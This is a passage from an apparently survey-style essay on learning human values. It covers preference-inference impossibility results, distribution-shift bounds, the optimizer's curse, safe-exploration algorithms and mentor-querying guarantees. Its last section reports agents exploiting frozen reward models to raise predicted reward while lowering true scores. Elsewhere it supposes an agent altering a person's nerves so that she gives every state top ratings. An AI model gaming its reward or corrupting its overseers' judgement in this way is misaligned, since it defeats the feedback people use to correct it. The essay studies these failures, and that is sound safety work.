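These results are less useful for states that nobody has entered. Cao and colleagues point out that we can learn nothing from a person's behaviour about the reward in a state she cannot reach. They also assume that one reward function holds across the environments, but a person's values may change with her circumstances.

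### Telling values from mistakes

Cao and colleagues assume that the person's errors take a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour π and contains all her rationality and all her biases:

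p(R) = π.

A learner sees π and has to recover R. But any R will do, because some planner produces π from it.

The driver who slows before every crossing may care about pedestrians and drive sensibly. He may value nothing and slow down out of habit. He may value making exactly the movements he makes, and perform them perfectly. Or he may want to hit pedestrians but always choose the action that serves his goal worst. All four explanations predict the same driving on every road. Asking him doesn't settle the matter, because his answer is one more action, and a man who wanted to seem murderous but always acted against his goals would say that he cares about pedestrians.

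An agent with no further information has no policy that guarantees a small loss. Any policy's loss under R plus its loss under −R equals the gap between the best and worst policies under R, because whatever the policy gains under one reward function, it loses under the other. At least one of the two losses is therefore half the gap or more. Applying this to the reward function with the widest gap gives Armstrong and Mindermann's "half-maximal regret".

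The usual response to such results is to apply Occam's razor, which here means preferring the explanation with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this fails. Any explanation must generate the driver's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. "He values nothing and acts out of habit" is barely longer than this minimum. The sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The murderous explanation is about the same length as the sensible one, since they differ by two minus signs.

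The argument about minus signs is a proof, provided that length is measured in a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, and supported this with evidence such as cultural differences in how people judge rationality. But the reversed values are a serious problem even without the conjecture, because an agent that gave equal weight to a set of values and its reverse would have no reason to prefer saving pedestrians to hitting them.

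Armstrong and Mindermann thought their result was "no reason for despair". People infer each other's values all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hoped a few would be enough. It's easy to suggest some. If we assume that people facing easy choices usually pick what they consider better, the driver is neither perverse nor indifferent. If we assume that people sometimes make mistakes, he doesn't value every movement he makes.

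Modest assumptions can rule out absurd explanations of a person's behaviour, but a value learner also has to get the size of ordinary biases roughly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person may depart from each standard model of behaviour before the inferred rewards go wrong. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found that very mild mistakes in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the rewards. The errors may be smaller in practice, but the result still weakens the case for relying on modest assumptions, because a modest assumption can be slightly false.

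### From average error to the agent's error

Suppose that the learner has chosen a value model and that the model makes errors of size e(s) in each state s. Let p(s) be the share of the training distribution that falls in that state, and q(s) the share of the agent's time spent there. Multiplying and dividing by p(s) gives

agent's mean error = Σ q(s) · e(s) = Σ [q(s) / p(s)] · p(s) · e(s).

Replacing each ratio q(s)/p(s) with the largest one, C, can only raise the total. So

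agent's mean error ≤ C × (mean error on the training distribution).

Under the density-ratio bound, a model's mean error in the states an agent visits is at most its mean training error times the largest ratio of a state's share of the agent's time to its share of the training distribution. Suppose a model is perfect except in states that make up 0.1 percent of the training distribution, where it is wrong by 1. Its mean training error is 0.001. If an agent spends a tenth of its time in those states, the ratio is 100 and the mean error is 0.1. If it spends all its time there, the ratio is 1,000 and the mean error is 1. The bound is exact in both cases, so it can't be tightened without more information about where the errors are. If the agent enters a state with no share of the training distribution, such as the lava in the later Lavaland experiment, the ratio is infinite and the bound places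 no limit on the error.

The ratio of a state's probability under the agent to its probability in the data can grow quickly over a series of choices. If the people in the data chose between two actions at random and the agent always takes the same one, the ratio is 2 after one step and 1,024 after ten, provided that each series of choices leads to a different state. The agent may therefore reach a state that hardly appears in the data, even if each action seems ordinary.

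Researchers who study learning from recorded experience call such ratios concentrability coefficients. They usually measure how far the best policy departs from the policy that generated the data. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) extends the measure to cases where the environment has also changed. The best policy matters because an agent that underrates it can choose a worse one. If the model's average error is at most 0.1 on the policy the agent chooses and 0.2 on the best policy, the chosen policy can be worse than the best by up to 0.3.

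One response is to weight each training example by the ratio of how often the agent will encounter such a case to how often it appears in the training data, so that errors count most where the agent will go. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this kind of weighting to reward models and derives an error bound for it. Weighting makes better use of rare examples but can't make up for cases missing from the training data.

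### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The density-ratio bound holds even for the worst arrangement of errors. Choosing the option with the highest estimated value tends to select one that the model overestimates, even when the errors are random. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed this effect in decision analysis, where people compare investments or projects by their estimated value.

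Suppose an agent's estimate of each option's value is right on average, and the agent picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, so on average it is at least as high as the best option's true value. The true value of the option picked can't be higher than that. On average, therefore, the agent overestimates the value of the option it picks, or at best estimates it correctly.

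For 100 equally good options the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let the errors be independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and let F(x) be the probability that one error is below x. The probability that all 100 are below x is F(x)^100, which falls to one half at about x = 2.46. The average of the largest error is

∫ x · 100 · F(x)^99 · f(x) dx ≈ 2.51,

where f is the normal density. The best-looking option is thus overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 10 options the figure is 1.54, and with 1,000 it is 3.24, so a wider search makes things worse, though ever more slowly.

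The effect shrinks when some options really are better than others, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three equally good options, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the original paper gave 0.22, but their 2007 correction raised the figure to 0.54.

When the options are equally good, the agent gets less than it estimated but loses nothing by its choice. It does lose when its errors are larger for some options than for others. Suppose 50 familiar options are each worth 1, with typical errors of 0.1, and 50 unfamiliar ones are each worth 0, with typical errors of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.2 among the familiar options and about 2.2 among the unfamiliar ones, and the agent will pick an unfamiliar option more than 99 percent of the time.

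Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction, which they described as disciplined skepticism. It pulls each estimate towards the average for such options:

corrected estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − average),

where τ is the spread of true values and σ the typical size of the error. In the example the average is 0.5 and so is τ. The familiar winner stays at about 1.2, while the unfamiliar one falls from 2.2 to about 0.85, so the agent now chooses correctly. The best form of correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that different methods suit a decision-maker who wants an accurate value for the winner and one who wants to avoid a bad choice.

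But the agent could make this correction only because it knew that its errors were ten times as large for unfamiliar options. An agent that measured its errors on familiar options and assumed that they were the same everywhere would barely correct the unfamiliar estimates, and would still choose wrongly. (Later measurements of reward models show how severe over-optimization becomes in practice.)

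### Bounds from a few demonstrations

A learner can also keep many candidate reward functions and calculate how badly its plan might do under them. Brown and Niekum (2017) made this practical in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They had in mind, for example, a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the possible loss were too high, the robot could ask for more demonstrations before touching a patient.

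The method samples many reward functions, drawing more often those that better explain the demonstrations. For each function, it finds the best possible policy and calculates how much worse the robot's policy would do. It then sorts these losses from smallest to largest and picks one near the top. With 1,000 independent samples, there would be 95 percent confidence that the 961st loss is at least as large as the true 95th percentile. Using the 961st loss instead of the 950th allows for sampling error.

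Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 small grid worlds with randomly chosen rewards. The average bound was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and the actual loss fell within the bound 98 percent of the time. An older bound, which doesn't account for how likely each reward function is, gave 143 and 48, and would have required 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

In a driving simulator, one demonstration of safe driving was enough to rank three policies correctly. The bound on the loss was 0.85 for a policy that drove carefully, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A cruder worst-case bound ranked the careful policy last because it kept to the right-hand lane, while the other two were closer to the demonstration in how they divided their time among the lanes.

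The method assumes that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(cQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and c is how reliably she is assumed to choose well. When Brown and Niekum had the demonstrator act at random 20 percent of the time, values of c from just above 1 to 10 gave reliable bounds. With c at 50, the method treated random moves as evidence of her preferences and often underestimated the loss. They left choosing c for a particular person to later work.

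The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already has. This was true by construction in the grid worlds, but it might not be in the heated flat. If the agent considers only straight lines, the four ratings leave it with one candidate, and it calculates no loss from setting the heating to 40 degrees. The actual loss is 32, because the person's comfort is −22 when it could have been 10. Adding the bent curve to the candidates helps if the agent assigns it a high enough probability. At 50 percent, the 95 percent bound rises to 32. At 4 percent, the bound is zero again, because it ignores the worst 5 percent of cases. Since the ratings can't change these probabilities, the bound depends entirely on what the designer believed beforehand.

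### What accuracy on held-out data licenses

Developers usually test a value model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. If the model has an error of 1 on 0.1 percent of states, as in the earlier example, a test on 1,000 random states has a 37 percent chance of including none of the bad states. A test needs about 3,000 states to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A larger test would only confirm the true mean error of 0.001.

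*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the data are unlimited and cover every option. The options run from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises steadily to 1 at option 0.99 and then drops to 0 at option 1. A straight line through zero fits this well, with a mean squared error of about 0.003. An optimizer that uses the line picks option 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 but the true outcome is 0. Splitting the data in two and checking one half's model against the other's doesn't reveal the error, because both halves produce the same line.

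Researchers often use a model to estimate the gain from decisions that a model helped them choose. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that used a fitted model to improve decisions and reported the gain. All but two relied on a model to estimate the gain, and 25 of those 53 cited the model's accuracy as a justification. Bastani and colleagues also simulated a scheme for matching refugees to cities in which no matching could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60 percent. Real matching schemes may still work, and after seeing this criticism, the team behind one of them produced new estimates that did not rely on a predictive model.

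Estimates of how a new policy would perform, when based on records of old decisions, use only the cases in which the old decision matches the one the new policy would make. They weight each case by the new policy's probability of making that decision divided by the old policy's. This requires old decisions that were partly random, with known probabilities. It also requires a lot of data when the ratio is large. If people made the new policy's choice in one case out of a thousand, 10,000 records contain about ten useful ones.

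Held-out accuracy justifies confidence in an agent that stays close to the data. If the model's mean error on held-out data is 0.001 and no state is more than ten times as common for the agent as in the data, the model's mean error over the states the agent reaches is at most 0.01. An agent that chose at random from the tenth of recorded options the model rates highest would satisfy this condition. It would give up some of the benefit of searching for the best option, but its designer would know roughly how far to trust it.

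For an agent that goes beyond the states in the training data, the relevant test uses the states its own policy leads to. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models to solve hard problems, measures error on the states the learner visits, and its result contains no density ratio. A value learner would need people to rate those states, either after the agent has acted or by imagining them.

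## Algorithms that extend a trusted region with proven guarantees

Fixed data place no limit on a value model's error in states that the data don't include. An agent that can collect more data can move a short way past the states it knows, measure how good the new states are, and use the result to decide how much further to go. Engineers have tuned drones this way, and several of their algorithms come with a proof that the machine will almost certainly never enter a bad state. Similar proofs exist for agents that can ask a competent person what to do.

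All the proofs depend on assumptions about what the agent is learning. An engineer can often justify those assumptions for a motor or a hillside, but it is less clear that they hold for human values.

### Expanding a safe set

In 2015, Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, which looks for a machine's best setting without trying any that would perform below a critical level. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to several safety limits and used it to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone. The paper separates safety from performance because a controller can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot its limits. A value learner could use the same separation, since people can often reject a state without being able to rank the acceptable ones.

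The agent starts from a safe seed, a set of states it already knows to be acceptable. Without one, it would have no safe first trial. In robotics, a simulation or an expert can often supply a setting that is safe but performs poorly. The agent also needs a limit L on how fast value can change with distance. If value could jump anywhere, a measurement in one state would reveal nothing about its neighbours. With the limit, the agent can trust a new state s if some state s′ that it already trusts satisfies

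lower limit at s′ − L × (distance from s′ to s) ≥ threshold,

where the lower limit is the least that the value at s′ could plausibly be.

Suppose the states lie along a line, value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and anything below 0 is unacceptable. The agent starts at position 0 and moves right:

| Position measured | Lower limit there | Agent trusts states up to | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
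| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The steps shrink because the agent can move forward only by its measured margin above the threshold, which falls to zero as it approaches a bad state. Suppose value falls steadily from 0.6 at position 0 to 0 at position 1, and the agent always measures exactly at the edge of its trusted region. The edge moves to 0.6, then 0.84, then 0.936. Each step covers 60 percent of the remaining distance, so the agent can get arbitrarily close to position 1 without passing it.

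A cautious choice of L slows the agent down a lot. If the designer allows for a slope of 10 instead of 1, each step covers only 6 percent of the remaining distance, and the agent needs 38 measurements instead of 3 to cover nine tenths of the way. Inexact measurements stop the agent early. If the lower limit is always 0.06 below the true value, the margin reaches zero at position 0.9, and repeating the same measurements won't take the agent any further.

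### Where the lower limits come from

SafeOpt and its relatives calculate the limits with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel, which sets how closely the values of two states tend to go together. After each measurement, the process gives every state an estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near measured states and larger further away. The limits are

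estimate ± √β × standard deviation,

and the agent keeps the tightest limits it has found so far. The trusted region therefore never shrinks.

The agent considers measuring only those trusted states where a result equal to the upper limit would let it trust a new state. In the example, a measurement at position 0.2 with an upper limit of 0.3 could certify states only up to 0.5, which the agent already trusts, so it rules out that position. Among the remaining candidates, it measures the one with the widest gap between its upper and lower limits.

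The size of β determines how cautious the agent is. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, used

β = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ)

in their proof. B limits how irregular the value function can be, γ is the most that t measurements could reveal about it, and δ is the acceptable probability of ever visiting an unsafe state. For the first measurement, with B and γ both 1 and δ at 5 percent, β is about 8,070. The lower limit is then 90 standard deviations below the estimate, and an agent that used it would hardly move.

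Later formulas require far fewer standard deviations. The formula in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) gives a little over 4 for the same inputs, if the bound on measurement noise is also 1. Bottero and colleagues also dropped the slope limit, which they called difficult to set in practice, and relied on the Gaussian process alone to judge unmeasured states. Their formula still contains B, so the designer has to say in advance how irregular the function can be.

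### Getting there and getting back

SafeOpt can try any setting it trusts immediately, but a robot on a hillside has to travel to each new location. Turchetta and colleagues adapted the method to such cases as SafeMDP, which adds two conditions. The agent must be able to reach a new state directly from the trusted region, and it must then have a path back that passes only through safe states. A flat spot at the bottom of a steep crater may be safe in itself, but it fails the second condition because the robot can't safely climb out.

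Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent visits no unsafe state. They also proved that, after finitely many measurements, the agent trusts every state that any such method could certify from the same seed with measurements of accuracy ε. Halving ε requires at least four times as many measurements. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly where each of its actions leads.

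The test used height data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the threshold was set for 25 degrees to leave a margin. One corner had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP avoided the hill and the crater and explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach.

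Simpler methods did worse. Without the check for a way back, the rover soon got stuck. Without the check on slopes, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe climb. A rover that always measured the most uncertain safe place, whether or not this could extend the region, stayed safe but explored only a small part of it.

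These results don't test the guarantee, because the rover ran with β fixed at 2 instead of the value in the proof. This put the lower limit only 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate. Even if the model is right, the true value will fall below such a limit about 8 percent of the time for a single prediction. Turchetta and colleagues explained that a guarantee over many steps makes the agent very conservative, since every step past the known region uses up some of the permitted probability of failure. They instead chose a setting that aims for safety in each round.

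*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) deals with actions that have random results, such as a rover skidding on sand or a household robot pushing unfamiliar objects in a pantry. The agent must be able to reach a new state and return from it without a random result taking it somewhere unsafe. If a rover can slide one square sideways on any move, it has to trust the squares beside its path as well as those on it. This narrows the usable region, and the agent needs to know the probability of each slide in advance.

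The check for a way back seems valuable for a value learner, but restoring the physical state may not be enough. The agent in the heated flat can turn the temperature down again after a bad experiment, but this won't undo heatstroke. If it has adjusted the person's nerves, it may be able to reverse the change but find that she no longer wants it to. Being able to restore the room doesn't mean the agent can restore her values, so it would have to count her earlier preferences as part of the state it must be able to restore.

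### Good states beyond a bad band

Suppose that in the example on the line, value drops below 0 between positions 1 and 1.2 and is excellent after that. The agent will never find the excellent states, because it can't certify any state past position 1. Value is 0 at position 1 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so a state 0.3 before position 1 is worth at most 0.3. Even an exact measurement of that state would certify states only up to position 1. If states vary in more than one dimension, there may be a path around the bad states, but otherwise the agent settles for the best state on its own side of them.

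People often cross such bands. For example, someone may put up with two months of dust and noise because she expects to love her renovated flat. An agent that must keep her comfort above a threshold at every moment can't start the renovation.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) offers a way around one version of the problem, in which a robot may have two separate groups of good control settings, with settings in between that would make it fall. SafeOpt treats a setting as a single choice that either works or fails. GoSafe uses the fact that a robot with bad settings usually takes a moment to fall, so someone watching could switch to better ones in time.

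GoSafe begins with an ordinary SafeOpt search. It then learns which settings can keep the robot safe from which starting positions, so that it can use those settings as backups. Finally, it tries any settings, including ones that may be unsafe. If the robot reaches the edge of the positions from which a backup is known to work, the algorithm switches to that backup and ends the trial.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that has to keep a pole balanced upright. The wider search began after 20 trials of the first kind and 100 of the second. Most trials in the wider search ended early, but it eventually found a second group of settings, slightly better than anything in the first. The pole never dropped, either in this run or when they repeated the whole procedure. A method that allowed failures found similarly good settings in 28 trials in one run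 and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe needed far more trials, which may be acceptable if the robot is fragile.

GoSafe can skip over bad settings, but the robot itself stays in trusted positions the whole time. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the best settings only if they too keep the robot inside the largest region it can learn to trust. A value learner could still use this method. For example, the heating agent could try an unusual schedule and abandon it as soon as the temperature reached the edge of the trusted range. But GoSafe wouldn't help with the renovation, because the dust and noise are unavoidable bad states. Someone would have to agree to them beforehand, based on a prediction that nobody has checked in this flat.

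### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn about an action by asking someone instead of trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when this is enough. At each of T steps, the agent meets a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm). The agent never observes these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps without catastrophe, minus its own.

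The agent needs some reason to believe that one answer applies to more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Their first result is that if the share of steps at which the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero as T grows, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. In that case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

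The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle. The safe action varies unpredictably from one section to the next. Take 10,000 sections and L = 1, which makes the worst risk 1 in 20,000 and the average risk of a wrong action 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns about a tenth of the sections at most. Elsewhere it can only guess, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Its probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is then at best about

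e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25),

or 1 in 77,000, even though no single mistake was at all likely to be disastrous.

This agent could have protected itself with 10,000 well-placed questions. But over a longer run the environment could have more sections, and if the agent asks less and less often, some number of sections will always make it fail.

The proof depends on a mentor whose behaviour can be as intricate as the environment requires. Plaut and colleagues' second result excludes such mentors by limiting the VC dimension of the policies the mentor might be following. This is the largest number of situations for which those policies can produce every possible pattern of actions. For the rule "open the window above a certain temperature" it is 1, because no rule of that kind opens the window at 20 degrees and keeps it shut at 25. With 10,000 independent sections it is 10,000. If the dimension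 is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places, the agent's regret and the share of steps at which it asks both fall to zero as T grows. (A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, removes the condition on the situations.)

The algorithm gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following. It occasionally asks the mentor what to do, at random steps, and lowers the weights of the policies that predicted the answer incorrectly. At each step it draws a policy according to the weights and looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the action that this policy recommends. If there is one, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. For a longer run, the agent uses a stricter standard of similarity. It then asks more questions in total, but at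 a smaller share of the steps.

### When mistakes change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, which it could perhaps do by achieving nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards and lets each action affect which states the agent can reach afterwards. This makes learning by trial and error difficult, as the paper illustrates with two unlabelled actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. An agent on its own can't tell which is which, and it gets only one attempt.

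Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the agent with a better policy that starts from the agent's current state. By that standard, an agent that has already done irreparable damage can still score well, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same state, let each act independently, and compare their total rewards.

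The agent may fall short of the mentor by reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached, and by choosing worse actions in those states. Plaut and colleagues showed that if an algorithm avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense, both shortfalls are small, and their total is at most T + 1 times the bound on the agent's regret about catastrophe. Since that bound falls towards zero as T grows, so does the average shortfall per step. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question also falls towards zero. The researchers believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that has infinitely many possible states and cannot start again.

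How fast the questions taper off depends on n, the number of features that describe a state. Apart from constant factors, their share after T steps is

T^(−1/(2n+2)).

After a million steps, this comes to 3 percent for one feature, 53 percent for ten and 93 percent for a hundred. With ten features, it would take about 10^44 steps to reach 1 percent. The agent has to ask questions across the whole space of states, which grows enormously with each added feature. Plaut and colleagues acknowledged that when n is large, the agent asks barely fewer questions than if it asked every time. They suggested that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number, since the mentor would no longer have to cover everything. Nobody has yet worked out how many questions this would save.

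Plaut and colleagues also defended local generalization. A spot of 3 millimetres on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as one of 3.1 millimetres. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, they argued, a good description of the two cases would place them far apart, and the assumption would still hold. The agent doesn't need that description, but it does need to know how far each new state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about. This argument makes the assumption hard to refute, because one can always blame an exception on the description, but the whole difficulty then lies in measuring distance. They compared knowing these distances to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution states, which nobody has.

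### Planning for the worst hypothesis

The slope rule and the mentor algorithm both rely on distance. An agent can also keep a list of hypotheses, work out each plan's worst result under any of them, and choose the plan whose worst result is best. The slope rule is a special case of this method, in which the list contains every function that fits the measurements and stays within the slope limit.

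In the heated flat, the bent curve never predicts more comfort than the straight line, so a pessimistic agent plans by the curve and picks 24 degrees, no matter how probable the line is.

But many functions besides these two fit the ratings. If the list includes a curve that starts to fall at 22 degrees, the agent stays at 22. If it includes curves that drop sharply everywhere between the rated temperatures, the agent can choose only among the four rated temperatures. If it includes the hypothesis that the ratings no longer apply, no temperature is safe. A pessimistic agent therefore has to ignore some hypotheses, usually the least probable ones. If the bent curve is among them, the agent may still pick 40 degrees.

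Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter studied an idealized agent of this kind in 2020, which can also hand decisions to a mentor. Simpler pessimistic planners have since been tried in small simulated worlds. Plaut and colleagues noted in 2024 that methods that assign probabilities to hypotheses and ask for help have two demanding requirements. The list of hypotheses must contain the truth or something close to it, and the agent must be able to update all the probabilities. A short list makes updating easy but is unrealistic for most real environments.

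"Knows what it knows" learning, which Lihong Li and colleagues introduced in 2008, is stricter about mistakes. The learner must either predict accurately or output "I don't know", and it may do the second only a limited number of times. If a finite list of hypotheses contains the true one, the learner can meet this requirement by predicting only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and is given the correct answer, which eliminates at least one of them. With N hypotheses, this happens at most N − 1 times.

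Suppose a control panel has 1,000 buttons, exactly one of which is harmful. A learner that must never be wrong may have to ask about 999 of them. A learner that assumes each button is harmless until it finds out otherwise makes only one mistake, but that mistake is pressing the harmful button. The second learner would still rank higher under a theory that only counts mistakes.

The guarantee again depends on the list. In the heated flat, a learner whose list contained only straight lines would treat its prediction of comfort at 40 degrees as reliable.

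### Whether human values meet the assumptions

Safe-set expansion can work very well in the flat. If comfort below 0 is unacceptable and the slope limit is 2 points per degree, the rating of 8 at 22 degrees lets the agent trust temperatures up to 26. At 26 the person rates her comfort 6, which extends the trusted region to 29 degrees, exactly where her comfort reaches zero. The agent can also discover along the way that she likes 24 degrees best.

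The slope limit of 2 is correct, but the agent couldn't have learned it from the original ratings, which rise by only 1 point per degree. An agent that used a limit of 1 would trust every temperature up to 30 degrees, where her comfort is −2. The smoothness assumption therefore has the same weakness as the value model it is supposed to check, because both cover states that nobody has measured yet. A designer can choose a very high limit to be safe, but the agent will then need many more measurements.

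For some values, no distance limit would work. Whether a patient consented to an operation can depend on one word, and the physical difference between consent and refusal is tiny. A better description would include consent as a feature, as Plaut and colleagues' defence suggests, but somebody has to think of it first. The problem is worse when a value splinters. If the agent describes states only by temperature and the woman's reported comfort, its descriptions of a warm room and of a cold room with adjusted nerves may differ only in temperature. In a room at 24 degrees, which she already rates 10, a nerve adjustment that makes her rate every room 10 doesn't change the description at all, so the agent would measure a distance of zero and wouldn't ask.

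The easiest assumption to defend is the safe seed, a starting set of states known to be safe, because people already live in some states they find acceptable, or at least could say which ones they find unacceptable. SafeOpt and SafeMDP also assume that the function they learn stays fixed, which is harder to defend because people change. Since the trusted region never shrinks, an agent that learned in January that 22 degrees is fine for someone would still trust that temperature years later, when that person is old or ill. An agent that learns about people should give old measurements less weight over time, but then the proof that it never enters a bad state no longer applies as it stands.

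The algorithms allow for noisy measurements as long as the errors average out to zero, but people's errors often don't. Suppose the woman is polite and adds 3 points to every rating. The agent extends its region to 30.5 degrees, where her stated comfort is 0 and her real comfort is −3, and asking her again gives the same answer. A constant bias like this shifts the boundary by a limited amount, and a designer who knew its size could raise the threshold to compensate. The problem is much worse if a new state alters the judgement used to measure it. With her nerves adjusted, she gives every room a 10, so the agent never finds a reason to stop. Slow harms cause a similar problem, because the agent may have gone several steps further before anyone can report them. Developers who release an AI system gradually to more users have to allow for the same delay.

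A mentor can help with this, because the agent asks before it acts and the person answers with unaltered judgement. But regret measures only how far the agent falls behind the mentor. Plaut and colleagues thought that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build such an application without one. They had in mind mentors with years of relevant experience, such as a doctor supervising an AI doctor. Still, according to Plaut and colleagues in 2025, earlier work by Vanessa Kosoy showed that an agent can eventually outdo an imperfect mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, and that the list of possible environments is finite.

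A mentor has no relevant experience with questions like whether to make Armstrong's semi-sentient teddy bears. The proofs also require the mentor to have a fixed policy, and a person whose answer depends on the first analogy that comes to mind does not have one. The agent could still ask the mentor and would learn to act much as the mentor does. But if the mentor's answers about these states are little better than guesses, the proofs guarantee only that the agent will eventually do almost as well as someone guessing.

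## Measured errors of reward models away from their training data

The proofs for safe exploration require a designer to know how fast value can change between states. That rate is unknown for human values, but researchers can measure how quickly the errors of reward models grow outside their training data. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the item people prefer. Random guessing would have an accuracy of 50 percent.

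To measure a reward model's errors in new states, researchers need the true value of those states, and human judgements are expensive. Many researchers therefore use a simulated judge, such as a game's own score or a large reward model, in place of a person. They label the training data with it and can then use it to score any other state. These experiments measure how far the trained model departs from the simulated judge, but not how well the judge matches people.

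### A new agent with an old reward model

The Atari result that Leike and colleagues cited comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In nine games, a judge compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, while an agent trained. The reward model kept learning from the agent's latest play. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

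The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though having a finished reward model from the start should have made its task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found behaviour that dramatically raised the predicted reward while lowering the real score. The reward models had fitted their comparisons well, so poor fit was not the cause. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen models. A judge that kept giving feedback could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common. Even then, the real score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

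A rise in predicted reward doesn't by itself show that something is wrong. Leike and colleagues pointed out that designers have to distinguish loopholes from creative solutions like move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, a move no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favour.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the causes of these failures. Using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they varied how long the original agent practised while the reward model was learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model ran worse.

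The proposed explanation is that a well-practised agent mostly runs well, so most comparisons are between two good clips. The reward model then learns little about bad running or how to improve on it, yet every untrained agent starts by running badly. This remains a hypothesis, and in a simpler simulated world extra practice made no significant difference.

That simpler world had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. Since the original agent rarely left it, the comparisons contained little information about the outside room. The reward model could still give some outside squares very high scores, occasionally higher than anything inside. Some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. (Averaging five reward models removed these failures, and other experiments have tested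 such ensembles more widely.)

A developer who only wants the original agent can discard the reward model and ignore its errors away from the training data, but a value learner still needs the model to judge new plans.

### How far optimization can go

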